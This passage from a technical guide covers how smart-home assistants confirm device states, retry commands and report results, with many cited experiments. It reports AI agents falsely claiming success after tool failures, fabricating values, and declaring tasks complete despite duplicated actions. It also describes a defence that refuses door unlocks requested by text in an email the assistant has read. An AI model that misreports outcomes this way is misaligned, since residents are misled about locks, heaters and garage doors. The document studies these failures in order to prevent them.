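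The system can use the source of a command to help decide when to ask for confirmation. Turning on the heater at a resident's direct request needs no approval, but the same action right after the assistant has read an email is unusual enough to justify asking.

### Rules for the example lock and garage door

The household originally kept both doors off the assistant's list. Suppose it now wants to let in a repair engineer while everyone is at work, so the owner adds scripts that request approval before moving either door. The rules could be:

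| Action | A resident asks directly | The assistant has read outside text, or a camera event started the action |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the lamp on or off | Run | Run and notify |
| Turn the heater on | Run within its limits | Ask |
| Turn the heater off | Run | Run and notify |
| Lock the front door | Run | Run and notify |
| Unlock the front door | Ask on a resident's phone | Refuse |
| Open the garage | Ask on a resident's phone | Refuse |
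| Close the garage | Ask, with a live camera view | Refuse |

When the engineer arrives, a resident at work asks the assistant to unlock the door. The hub sends a message to that resident's phone, waits up to 60 seconds for a fingerprint, and unlocks the door only if it gets one. If the engineer's appointment email contains a request to unlock the door, the hub refuses the request without sending a message that a distracted person might approve. The resident can still open the door from the lock's own app.

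The garage door needs approval both to open and to close, whereas Alexa requires a code only for opening. That code protects against burglary, but closing the door can injure someone. A resident approving the closing from an office can't tell whether a child is standing underneath, so the approval request has to include a live picture. If the camera is offline, the hub should refuse to close the door remotely and leave it to someone who can see it.

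## What a reported device state shows

After a permitted command has gone out, the assistant usually tells the resident that it worked. For the heater, "it worked" can mean any of four things:

| Meaning | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The call returned | The turn-off tool finished without an error | The tool's result |
| The hub reports the new state | The plug's switch entity reads "off" | The hub's record |
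| The effect is observable | The heater has stopped drawing current | The plug's power meter |
| The effect has settled | The heater still draws nothing some minutes later | A second reading of the meter |

Each can be true without the next. If a garage door starts to close and then reverses, the effect is observable but doesn't last. They can also happen out of order, because some hubs record "off" before the plug has received the command.

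A returned call is the weakest evidence. In Home Assistant, it may mean only that the hub's software ran without raising an error.

Home Assistant advises owners to end a script with a message about the result, because a model that gets no message may invent one or respond as if the script had failed. But the owner writes this message in advance. If the "Lock up" script sends the lock command and then returns "The front door is locked", the model will repeat that sentence even if the bolt has jammed. A script can also return a variable, so a better version would wait a few seconds, read the lock's state and return that.

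Even an accurate reading is slightly old when it arrives. *PAIR* (2026), a simulator for household robots in smart homes, includes this delay. A command takes effect, or a state query reads the device, after a delay *d*, and the reply reaches the agent after 2*d*. If *d* is 0.3 seconds, the agent receives a value that was correct 0.3 seconds ago, and somebody may have switched off a lamp by hand since then.

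### How the hub gets its information

Some devices push their state to the hub, and the hub polls others. Home Assistant polls an entity unless the integration's developer turns polling off, according to its developer guide *Entity*. If the hub polls a lock once a minute and a resident turns the bolt by hand just after a poll, the hub's record stays wrong for almost a minute.

The developer also has to decide what the hub records just after it sends a command. With confirmation-gated reporting, the hub keeps the old state until the device acknowledges the command. With optimistic reporting, it records the new state immediately. The app then feels quick because the lamp's button changes as soon as someone taps it, but for a moment the record shows only the state the hub commanded.

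The first example in the developer guide is a switch whose turn-off function only changes a value in the hub's memory. It is teaching code, but if a developer added a line to send a radio command and changed nothing else, the switch would read "off" whether or not the plug received the command.

Home Assistant can mark a state as assumed when it is inferred from the last command instead of read from the device, as with televisions controlled by infrared. Home Assistant's *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) introduced this label. The setting is off by default, so if a developer forgets to turn it on, an inferred state looks the same as one read from the device. An owner can test a device by switching it off at the wall and then sending it a command from the hub. If the recorded state changes as though the command had worked, it is optimistic, meaning that the hub assumed the command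 succeeded.

### Subscriptions in Matter

Matter devices push their state through subscriptions. The chip maker Silicon Labs describes how these work in *The Matter Interaction Model*. For the heater's plug, the steps would be:

1. The hub asks for certain readings, such as the switch position, and proposes a minimum and a maximum interval between reports.
2. The plug sends the current values.
3. The hub acknowledges them.
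4. The plug confirms the subscription, with an identifying number and the final intervals.

From then on, the plug reports changes, but no more often than the minimum interval allows. If nothing changes, it sends an empty report before the maximum interval runs out to show that it is still connected. If the hub receives no report within the maximum interval, the subscription can end.

Battery-powered devices save energy by sending fewer of these empty reports. Silicon Labs' *Matter Intermittently Connected Devices (ICD)* explains that the device can choose a maximum interval between reports of up to an hour, or longer if the hub requested it. So if the battery in the garage door's sensor dies just after a report, the hub could keep showing "closed" for an hour while the door is open.

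Matter separates acknowledgements from reported states. When the hub sends "off", the plug acknowledges it with a response that gives the status of the command, and sends the new switch position in a report. A hub that has received only the response therefore doesn't yet have a reported state. The hub can also ask the plug not to send a response.

### "Unavailable", "unknown" and old readings

Home Assistant records a device's state as "unavailable" when it can't reach the device, to avoid showing the last known state as if it were current. Its guideline *Mark entity unavailable if appropriate* tells developers to use "unknown" when Home Assistant can fetch data but a particular value is missing. If a front door lock has either state, it should count as "not known to be locked".

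Devices that stop responding in standby are an exception. If the integration has another way to turn such a device on, for instance by infrared, the hub should show it as "off" instead of "unavailable". This is sensible for a television, but "off" then sometimes means only that the device is not responding.

Every Home Assistant entity also has three timestamps. "Last changed" records when the state last changed, and "last updated" records when the state or an attribute, such as a lamp's brightness, last changed. "Last reported" records when the integration last wrote the state, even if the value was the same. Home Assistant added the third timestamp because the hub had been discarding repeated values, so users couldn't tell whether a sensor was still sending anything (Home Assistant, 2024).

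A recent "last reported" time is good evidence that the reading is current. An old one is harder to interpret, because some integrations, such as the one for the messaging protocol MQTT, normally write a state only when something changes. If the heater's plug has read "off" since 10.14 p.m. and its last report is also from 10.14, the plug may be working normally with nothing new to report, or it may have lost its connection at 10.15.

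The record also contains a context, an identifier that links a state change to its cause, such as a user or an automation. This can help an owner work out whether the assistant's command or an automation that ran at the same time turned off the lamp.

### What the model has to look up

A model in an outside application such as Claude has to fetch device states with a separate tool, Get live context, so the hub may have a current reading that the model hasn't received. Home Assistant's developers explain in a code comment that keeping the states synchronized could put unnecessary load on the system, and that most actions don't depend on the current state.

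That is true of "turn off the heater", but not of "make it a bit brighter". In *LLM Static Context*, a user asked to raise the living-room light by 20 per cent and got more or less random results, because the model did not have the current brightness. Another user suggested telling the model to call the live-context tool first when someone asks for a relative change.

The same instruction would be useful for questions. If somebody asks "Is the garage closed?" and the model answers without calling the tool, the answer isn't based on a reading. A reading from earlier in the conversation isn't much better, because it stays in the model's context even if the door has since moved. The owner can see what an application receives by opening Home Assistant's read-only snapshot, which has the same contents as the tool's output.

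### The SimVerity experiment

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a command "worked" in one of the four senses but not in another. They took lamp commands that had passed in SimuHome, the simulator by Seo and colleagues, and repeated them on real smart lamps in a home that uses Home Assistant. After each command they waited a set time, only 0.05 seconds in some trials, then compared the hub's record with a camera's view of the lamp. Later they checked the settled state.

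They call it a false clearance when a command passes in the simulator but fails in the home. The false clearance risk is the probability of failure given a pass:

risk = P(fails in the home | passed in the simulator)

The camera first had to show that it could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one. The researchers took the median brightness of five frames in each state and accepted the camera only if

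|*L*<sub>on</sub> − *L*<sub>off</sub>| ≥ max(10, 20 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much frames of the same scene vary. With a MAD of 1.5, for example, the two medians would have to be at least 30 apart. If the camera didn't qualify, the trial counted as missing evidence, not as a pass.

The table shows the failures at each level. The last two rows come from a different test, in which a door sensor triggers the lamp.

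| Trials | Call returned | Reported state | Observed effect | Settled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, fixed commands (240) | 240 | 20 | 42 | 0 |
| Lamp, commands from a live agent (32) | 32 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Door sensor to lamp, first round (36) | not tested | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Door sensor to lamp, second round (96) | not tested | 41 | 31 | 0 |

All 240 commands eventually worked. The first figure looks alarming because the lamp's recorded state had not yet changed when the call returned. Zhan and colleagues give this explanation for the live agent, whose immediate check found the old state every time, and it probably applies to the fixed commands too. Software that treats a returned call as proof of success would have confirmed the change too early in every trial.

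All 20 failures in reported state seem to come from checks made after a delay of 0.05 seconds. The 42 failures in observed effect involved only "off" commands, with delays of up to 0.25 seconds. The lamps probably fade out, so the camera still detected light after the hub had recorded "off". In a pilot with one lamp, the camera still detected light in all five "off" trials with a delay of 0.1 seconds, although the hub's record was usually correct by then.

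If a home automation system records a device's new state as soon as it sends the command, the record is wrong until the device finishes responding. This hardly matters for a lamp that takes a quarter of a second to go out, because most language models take longer than that to write a reply. But a garage door may take 15 seconds to close, so an assistant relying on the record could tell the user that the door is closed while it is still moving.

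No lamp failed the settled check in 240 trials. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. It could possibly be higher, because the trials used the same few lamps in the same home.

The live agent ran DeepSeek-R1 32B and planned its steps before acting. Its camera pictures were taken 0.4 to 0.7 seconds later than intended. Because a fading lamp only gets darker, the delay could hide failures but not add any, so the true number of failures may be higher than 12. A second agent, using gpt-oss-20b, either took a different action from the one in the test or took none in 9 of its 32 trials, so the researchers didn't calculate failure rates for it.

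### From a door sensor to a lamp

In the other test, opening or closing a door triggered a sensor, and the hub then switched a lamp. The same sequence had already passed with virtual devices in the same Home Assistant software, so the failures must come from the real devices or the connection to them, not from a mistake in the hub's rules.

Over both rounds, the reported state failed in 53 of 132 trials and the observed effect in 38. With direct commands, the reported state failed less often than the observed effect. The reported state can miss a change the lamp has made or show one that hasn't happened.

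The second round took place in one day, with curtains to control the light. Six of its eight sessions gave the same results in all twelve trials. This suggests that the delays are regular, but it also means that the 96 trials provide less information than 96 independent trials would.

Regular delays are predictable. From the earlier trials, Zhan and colleagues estimated a risk for each kind of check as

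*r* = (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

where *k* is the number of failures among *n* commands that had passed. Forty-two failures in 240 would give 17.6 per cent. The full method makes separate estimates, for instance for "on" and "off". The researchers fixed these estimates before the door-sensor test and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower is better.

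| Prediction | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the earlier pass (1 per cent risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| SimVerity's risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Past timings for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |

Trusting the pass was the worst choice in both rounds. In the first round, with natural light, a simple table of how long each device had taken before seemed to do worse than SimVerity's own method, although three sessions are too few to be sure. In the second round, under steady conditions, the table did better. This is encouraging for households, because timing one's own devices is easy.

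A second simulator didn't help, because it makes the same assumption about timing as SimuHome. The two gave the same result in every case that both could evaluate, including 21 of 120 trials in which the camera later showed a failure.

### A television with the wrong state for minutes

The failures with lamps lasted less than a second, but the reported state of a television in the same home was wrong for much longer. When somebody turned the television on without using the hub, its reported state didn't change in any of the observation periods. In the two periods with the clearest timing, it stayed wrong for at least about 160 seconds.

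Commands to turn the television on from cold failed, but retries once it was warm sometimes worked. A successful command also corrected the recorded state. Rereading the state would not have corrected it, so a check that only reads the state would have missed the error. An assistant asked "Is the TV on?" would have wrongly answered no, based on a record that looked current.

### Two sites with no failures in reported state

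The researchers repeated the lamp test with devices from other makers, running 120 trials in an office and 80 in a second home. Every check of the returned call, the reported state and the settled state passed.

Zhan and colleagues attribute this to how the integrations report state. At both sites, the hub changed a relay's reported state only after the relay had acknowledged the command. In the second home, however, one optimistic record changed 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device did. During that time, a check of the record would have confirmed the command whatever the device did. If the command had been lost, the record could have stayed wrong until the device next reported.

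Owners choosing between two plugs should therefore prefer the one that reports a change only after confirming it, although this doesn't rule out stuck contacts. The cameras at these two sites were too slow to time effects of less than a second, so the clean results don't cover the observed effect at short delays.

The study's predictions come from one home and one combination of sensor and lamp, so it can't show how common such failures are in other homes. It opens with the example of a space heater on a smart plug, but for safety the researchers tested lights and harmless substitutes. The finding that every lamp settled correctly may not apply to a garage door, which can reverse halfway.

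### How long to wait before checking

The delay before a check can also change a model's measured success rate. GPT-4.1 scored only 44 per cent on vague complaints in SimuHome, partly because it told dimmable lights to change over two or three seconds and the simulator checked them immediately. When Seo and colleagues added a three-second wait, the score rose to 62 per cent, or nine more episodes out of 50. GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 62 per cent without the wait, had set the lights to change at once.

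The lower figure isn't simply a mistake in the test, because the prompt asked for immediate changes. Seo and colleagues also had a reason not to wait, since conditions in a room keep changing and a later reading may reflect something other than the command. In a real home, too, if the hub finds the lamp on ten minutes after turning it off, somebody may have turned it back on.

Two readings are better than one for devices that can change back. For the garage door, the first could come a second or two after the command, to check whether the door has started to move. The second could come a few seconds after the door's normal closing time has passed, which the owner can measure with a stopwatch. For the lamp, one reading after two or three seconds is enough.

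### An independent source for each device

Every source that could confirm the hub's record has its own gaps:

| Device | Independent source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Camera or light sensor | Daylight or another lamp can hide the change |
| Heater | Power meter in the plug | Zero watts may only mean that the heater's own thermostat has cut out |
| Heater | Room thermometer | It responds slowly, and sunshine or central heating can also warm the room |
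| Front door | Sensor for the bolt's position | The bolt can be out while the door stands ajar |
| Front door | Contact sensor on the frame | A closed door may be unlocked |
| Garage door | Contact sensor at the closed position | It can't tell a door that is slightly open from one that is fully open |

The heater is the hardest to check because two switches are in series, one in the plug and one in the heater's thermostat. For a 1,500-watt heater, the plug's two readings could combine in four ways:

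| Switch reads | Meter reads | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1,500 W | The heater is running |
| On | 0 W | The heater's thermostat has cut out, its knob is off, or somebody has unplugged it |
| Off | 0 W | The plug has cut the power, or its contacts are stuck and the heater's thermostat happens to be open |
| Off | 1,500 W | The plug's contacts are stuck |

The third row is the most likely to mislead. If the room is already warm when the assistant turns the heater off, the heater's thermostat may be open, so the meter shows zero even if the plug's contacts are stuck. The heater would then start again when the room cooled. To detect this, the hub has to monitor the meter for as long as the thermostat might stay open, which could be half an hour or more. If the meter shows the heater drawing power before the command and drops to zero just after it, that is stronger evidence that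 the plug has cut the power than a zero alone.

The meter and the switch also share a plug and a network connection, so if the plug goes offline, both readings may go out of date. A thermometer on another device avoids that problem but may take several minutes to show a change.

The front door needs two sensors, one for the bolt and one for the door. Zhan and colleagues note that smart locks check their own bolts and that Home Assistant polls Schlage's locks every 30 seconds. A check one second after the command could therefore return the old state even if the lock has worked.

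Contact sensors can also report too many events. In SimVerity, opening and closing a door 20 times should have produced 40 state changes, but the hub recorded 85. An automation that counts openings would miscount with such a sensor. For the garage, it is safer to use the sensor's latest reading after the door has had time to finish moving.

How well a camera can show whether a lamp is on depends heavily on the surrounding light. Zhan and colleagues discarded one session because the camera's exposure drifted, one at dusk because it couldn't separate two lamps, and another at midday because a lit lamp looked too much like an unlit one. Infrared night vision and direct sunlight caused trouble later. A household camera would face the same conditions every day, so it is a poor choice as the only check on a lamp. It is a worse choice for a heater, which may look the same whether it is on or off.

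Before relying on a sensor, the owner can put the device into each state by hand and check that the readings clearly differ. For the garage door, that includes stopping it halfway. If the sensor reads "closed" when the door is a foot off the ground, the owner needs to move the sensor before the assistant uses it to answer whether the house is secure.

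## Confirming the result and deciding whether to retry

Once each device has an independent source of evidence, the hub can check the result of every command. The result is confirmed if a valid reading shows the requested state, and contradicted if a valid reading shows a different state. Without a valid reading, the result is undecided.

Only a contradicted result can justify sending the command again. If the result is undecided, the assistant should take another reading and, if that doesn't help, stop and tell the user. Missing evidence doesn't mean the command failed, because a garage door can close while its sensor is offline.

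### The check after each command

The hub's check could look like this:

```
check(command):
  ready = command.sent + longest_delay + settling_time
  wait for a reading taken after ready
  if no such reading arrives          -> undecided
  if it describes the wrong entity    -> undecided
  if it shows the requested state     -> confirmed
  otherwise                           -> contradicted
```

The longest delay is the most time the command could take to reach the device, and the settling time is how long the device then needs to act. Even the lamps that Zhan and colleagues tested sometimes failed a check made too early and passed a later one. A garage door reads "not closed" while it is still moving, so a check at that point can't show whether the command worked.

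The entity matters as much as the time. For the heater, the hub should read the plug's power meter, not its switch.

If a sensor reading contradicts the expected result, the hub may retry the command but doesn't have to. If a heater's meter still shows 1,500 watts after an "off" command, sending the command once more is harmless and may work. If the second command also fails, the plug's contacts have probably stuck, and somebody has to unplug the heater. When a garage door fails to close, a bicycle or a child may be in the way. The resident approved only one attempt, so the hub has to show a new picture and get approval again before retrying.

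Checking before retrying has done well in tests. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a similar check between an agent and its tools. After a timeout or another unclear reply, their software reads the state and gets an answer of true, false or unknown. It resends the command only if the answer is false, and at most once. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, did simulated office tasks such as activating a customer's account and sending exactly one welcome message.

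At the highest fault rate, an agent without the check duplicated an action in 72 per cent of its runs on that task. The check reduced this to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 100 per cent. There were only 25 runs of each kind. The researchers had also told the unchecked agent to retry blindly, so a more careful agent would have narrowed the gap.

In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80 per cent of runs, against 72 per cent for one that checked and then retried, and the version without retries duplicated fewer actions. The researchers treat the two as comparable, which suggests that a household loses little by not retrying commands to a device that can hurt someone.

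Their algorithm returns "failure" if every reading is inconclusive. A home system should report that case separately, because a resident who hears that the garage door failed to close may press the button and open a door that had actually closed.

### "Close" and "toggle"

"Close" is idempotent, but "toggle" isn't, since it works like pressing the button on the garage wall.

Suppose the hub sends a command to an open door, gets no reply and then reads "open" from the sensor. The command may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or the door may have closed since the sensor last reported. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, judge an agent's decision by working out its effect in every situation that fits the evidence. Their method gives these outcomes for the garage:

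| Next step | The command never arrived | The command is still on its way | The door has closed but the reading is old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "toggle" again | The door closes | One toggle starts the door and the other may stop or reverse it | The door opens |
| Send "close" again | The door closes | The door closes | The door stays closed |
| Do nothing more | The door stays open | The door closes | The door stays closed |

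A second toggle reliably works in only one of the three situations. RetryBench counts it as an unsupported retry even when it happens to close the door. This rule is sensible because the same decision could open the garage of an empty house the next time.

Some "close" commands may work as toggles. If an opener accepts only button presses, its integration might carry out "close" by pressing the button whenever the sensor reads "open", so the command would open a closed door if the reading were out of date. The owner can test for this by sending "close" twice in quick succession with nobody near the door. If the second command stops the door, the action isn't idempotent.

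Relative commands such as "two degrees warmer" have the same weakness, because carrying one out twice raises the target by four degrees. The hub can avoid this by reading the current target, say 20 °C, and sending "set to 22" instead.

Idempotent commands can still do harm if they arrive late. An "off" command that takes five minutes to reach the heater could switch it off after somebody has turned it back on. Commands queued during an outage can cause the same problem.

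### Why checking alone isn't enough

It might seem that a patient system could simply keep reading the sensor until it was sure. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved in September 2026 that this can't guarantee exactly one effect if a late command may arrive at any time. The proof concerns actions that aren't idempotent, such as "toggle", and compares two situations that both begin with a timeout:

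1. In the first situation, the command never reaches the door. Only another command can close it, so a system that is certain to finish the job within some time *T* has to resend within *T*.
2. In the second situation, the command is merely slow and acts after a delay δ.
3. Readings lag behind events by up to λ. Until the slow command has acted and the readings have caught up, every reading is the same in both situations.
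4. If δ is longer than *T* + λ, the system has to decide before any reading can differ. It resends in the first situation, so it also resends in the second.
5. The slow command then acts as well, and the door receives two toggles.

The system could refuse to resend, but then the door would stay open in the first situation.

*ADF-EA*, a 2026 paper from Huawei by Li, Liang and colleagues, gives a related proof that doesn't depend on delay. It considers an action that has worked in one history and failed in another, when the system can't observe any difference between the two. It shows that no system can then guarantee all three of never falsely claiming success, never duplicating the action, and always finishing the job. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a system that is certain to retry eventually in the history where the action failed is also certain to retry in the one where it worked.

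A garage door with a dead sensor fits this description. Of the three guarantees, the one to give up is finishing the job, because a resident can usually go and look at the door.

### How long to wait

If the delay has a known limit, the problem in the first proof does not arise. The hub waits until the command can no longer arrive and the readings are up to date, then checks the result.

Suppose a command may reach a lamp up to 10 seconds after the hub sends it, and the hub polls the lamp every 30 seconds. In the worst case, the hub polls just before the command arrives at 10 seconds, so the next poll comes just before 40 seconds. If the hub waits 40 seconds, it therefore has a reading from after the last moment when the command could have arrived. For slower devices, the wait also has to include the settling time:

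wait = longest delay + settling time + polling interval

A garage door that takes 15 seconds to close would need 55 seconds. If the hub can request a reading immediately, it can leave out the 30 seconds for polling.

An agent deciding whether to resend a command can easily allow for delayed readings but forget that the command itself may be delayed. In 123 episodes of Li's experiments, the command was late and the agent waited at least a minute before resending it. All 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the documented lag in the readings, counting from the error message, but had not allowed for the time the original command might still take.

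Matter's time window for unlock commands limits the delay. According to Silicon Labs, a timed transaction of this kind usually stays open for a few seconds, and an ordinary one indefinitely. In an example from Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Interaction Model and interaction types*, the controller announces a 5-second limit, waits for the lock to acknowledge it, and then sends the unlock command and PIN.

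The Matter Handbook's *Interaction Model* explains that Matter introduced timed transactions to stop an attack that exploits retries. A thief intercepts an unlock command and jams the radio so that it doesn't reach the lock. The controller gets no reply and sends a second command, which the thief also intercepts. The thief then delivers the first command, so that everything seems normal, and keeps the second to open the door later. A timed transaction sets a limit after which the lock rejects the stored command.

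That 5-second limit covers only the last step, from the controller to the lock, and starts when the controller opens the transaction. A command can wait much longer on a manufacturer's server before it reaches the controller.

Waiting helps less when there is no reliable limit on how late a command can arrive. When every late command in Li's tests arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds produced exactly one effect in 43 per cent of episodes, and waiting 120 seconds did so in 99 per cent. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting five minutes worked in 67 per cent of episodes. Waiting an hour, which few people would do to find out whether their garage was closed, worked in 84 per cent.

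### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a command and the receiver stores. If another command arrives with the same key, the receiver returns the original result without acting again. The sender can therefore keep resending until it gets an acknowledgement, which means that the action ran exactly once. This works even for "toggle", however late the first copy arrives.

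The sender has to attach the key to the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, because the receiver treats a request with a new key as a new action. The receiver also has to keep each key for longer than any copy of the request could take to arrive.

An owner can't add idempotency keys to a garage opener that doesn't support them, but a hub could still use them for the assistant's tool calls, so that a repeated call didn't toggle the door twice. The door could still toggle twice if the hub repeated its own command to the opener. An absolute command such as "close" is the better protection there.

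### The LIMBO experiments

Li measured how agents cope with these faults in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for jobs such as billing, sending email and releasing software. LIMBO caused a fault during a chosen call and kept a ledger of everything that actually happened. Li graded 25,930 episodes across nine models. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

| Fault | What the agent saw | What had happened | Duplicates |
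|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout | The action had worked | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | A server error | The action had worked | 8% |
| Late command | A timeout | The action took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| Repeated delivery | A success message | The network had delivered the command twice | 74% |

When an acknowledgement was lost, the strong models did well because they checked whether the action had happened before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 per cent of those episodes. Checking did not help when a command was delayed, because the agents checked too early and then sent the command again. When a command was delivered more than once, the agents had no reason to check, and only a key attached to the command in advance could have prevented the duplicate.

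Most of the services didn't accept keys. When Li changed them to accept one for every action that wasn't already idempotent, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The agents used the keys in 98 per cent of episodes without further prompting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. None of the 432 retries that reused a late command's original key produced a duplicate.

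When software between the model and the tools automatically retried every timed-out call, the share of episodes in which the action took effect exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. An owner who turns on automatic retries in a hub should therefore limit them to idempotent actions.

Letting an assistant check the result of an action can also do harm if the readings are slow. Agents duplicated about 30 per cent of the actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13 per cent of those they could not check. When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer. Similarly, a garage sensor that reports late could lead an assistant to send a second command when, without the sensor, it would have asked a resident.

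The agents rarely noticed their duplicates. In 90 per cent of episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain.

Li also found that the wording of the task affected how often actions were duplicated. Each task ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that an immediate check could have resolved, mostly because the weaker models became less careful.

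LIMBO tested digital services, not household devices. These rates probably overstate the problem for most of what an assistant does in a home, because repeating a "lock" command changes nothing, whereas repeating an email command sends a second email. The rates also don't provide a failure rate for a garage opener with a single button, though the proof does apply to one because it assumes only that commands and readings are slow.

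### Why the hub should choose the key

A model can use the wrong key even when it has a valid one. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues told three OpenAI models that a call had timed out in one of four simulated software tasks. They gave the models the original key and explained that only a retry with that key was safe. In some prompts, they also mentioned a second key that offered no protection.

When the prompt labeled the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt labeled it an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Across other wordings, Luna chose correctly in 27 of 120 decisions when the label mentioned recovery and 113 of 120 when it was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made the right choice every time.

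The order of the options also affected the models' choices, although it had no effect on whether a retry was safe. In a second test without keys, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first.

These results come from four invented tasks and a handful of phrases, and in most homes a model won't see two keys. They are still a good reason to have the hub's code create the key, store it and decide whether a retry is allowed, so that the model can't undo the protection by misreading a label.

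### Device contracts and repairs

Li and colleagues at Huawei designed ADF-EA to put such decisions in code. Each thing a device can do has a contract with four parts. A contract for closing the example garage door might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Rule for "close the garage door" |
|---|---|
| Conditions for use | A resident has approved this attempt after seeing a live picture |
| Intended effect | The door is fully closed |
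| Evidence | The sensor at the closed position reads "closed" after the door has had time to finish |
| Recovery | If there is no reading, read again twice and then stop; a second attempt needs new approval |

The model uses the contract to plan, and separate software uses it to allow or refuse each command, judge the evidence and decide whether the task is finished. The software never counts a device's success message as evidence that the command took effect. In one simulated heating process, it accepts that the temperature has reached its target only after three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C. The readings must be a second apart, no more than 20 seconds old, and from a sensor separate from the heater.

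ADF-EA distinguishes a retry from a repair. A retry repeats an action that valid evidence shows to have failed. A repair restores a state that the system had confirmed but that has since changed. For example, a bedtime routine might close the garage door, confirm that it is closed and then prepare to arm the alarm. If somebody opens the door in between, closing it again is a repair, and the first "close" still counts as a success. ADF-EA allows a repair only if a current reading shows that the state has changed and the next step needs the original state. Repairs don't count towards the retry limit.

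The distinction stops an agent from calling a blind retry a "repair". If it is still unclear whether the first "close" worked, the software lets the agent only take another reading or stop. But even a valid repair may be unwanted in a home, because the person who opened the garage may be standing in the doorway. The contract would have to require a resident's approval for repairs too.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with three alternatives in 17 simulated conditions, including old readings, readings about the wrong object and commands with unknown results. The alternatives were Li and colleagues' reconstruction of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' method of verifying before a retry; ToolGate, which checks conditions before and after each call; and a system that simply passed commands on. The task could be finished in 14 of the conditions, and the other three tested whether the system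 would stop.

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verify before retry | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with valid evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Accepted as finished when it wasn't (of 17) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Improper repeats | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Commands that broke a rule | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because ADF-EA's designers chose the conditions and the rules, and the other methods had no software for enforcing some of those rules, such as a limit on the total number of commands. Verifying before a retry also reached the physical goal in all 14 conditions, although not always with valid evidence. Each method ran once per condition, without a language model. In a separate test of six new combinations of actions, the other three methods completed all six, but ADF-EA completed five because its software couldn't represent a goal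 of leaving something as it was.

The household tests did use language models. In one, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 MAX to turn off a light, close a door and lock it in a simulated room. Without ADF-EA, each model falsely declared success in 6 of 18 runs. For each model, the door had jammed open in three of those runs, and the command to close it had no effect in the other three. With ADF-EA, neither model falsely declared success, though a connection fault cut short two of the GLM runs. Both models still finished all nine runs in which the task was possible.

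With the extra control, DeepSeek needed 118 calls to the model instead of 89, partly because it kept proposing actions that the software refused.

A smaller test used AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, where an agent had to put an object in a cabinet or box and close it. In three runs, the researchers shut the container after the agent had opened it. ADF-EA allowed one repair each time, and the agent finished the job. In three other runs, the agent put the object inside, but the software received no evidence of this. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to put the object in again, which left the containers open and the tasks unfinished. The agents stopped without claiming success.

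All these devices were simulated, and people wrote the contracts used in the experiments. ADF-EA assumes that the contracts are correct and the sensor readings are accurate. If a contract treated an extended bolt as proof that the front door was secure, the system would confirm that the house was secure even if the door was ajar.

### What the assistant should tell the user

A model can misreport a result even when the hub has classified it correctly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 simulated tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and examined 3,600 replies. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed a success they had no evidence for in 22.8 per cent of replies. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3 per cent. Requiring four labelled fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8 per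 cent.

The share of replies that people judged useful also rose, from 74.9 to 98.8 per cent. But the test contained only failures, so it can't show whether the four fields would make an assistant doubt commands that had worked.

Pressure from the user seems to make false claims more likely. Under ordinary instructions, three of the models had false-claim rates close to zero in neutral tasks, but the rates reached 85 per cent in tasks that forced a choice. A resident who says "just tell me yes or no, is the garage shut?" applies the same kind of pressure, so the assistant needs to be allowed to answer "I don't know".

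The hub can make an honest answer easier by stating that it has no valid reading. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25 per cent of failures. It attributes this largely to replies that didn't declare the failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate to about a tenth. Incomplete replies are especially risky. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), partial data led to invented answers in up to 38 per cent of cases, while a flat refusal usually led to an honest report. If the hub can read the lock but not the garage, it should return "garage: no valid reading" instead of leaving the garage out.

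Asking a second model to review the final message is a weak safeguard if that model sees only the wording. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models acting as judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. It is safer for the hub to write the first sentence from its own classification and let the model add the rest. The three messages could be:

| Result | Message to the resident |
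|---|---|
| Confirmed | "The garage door is closed. Its sensor reported this at 10.42." |
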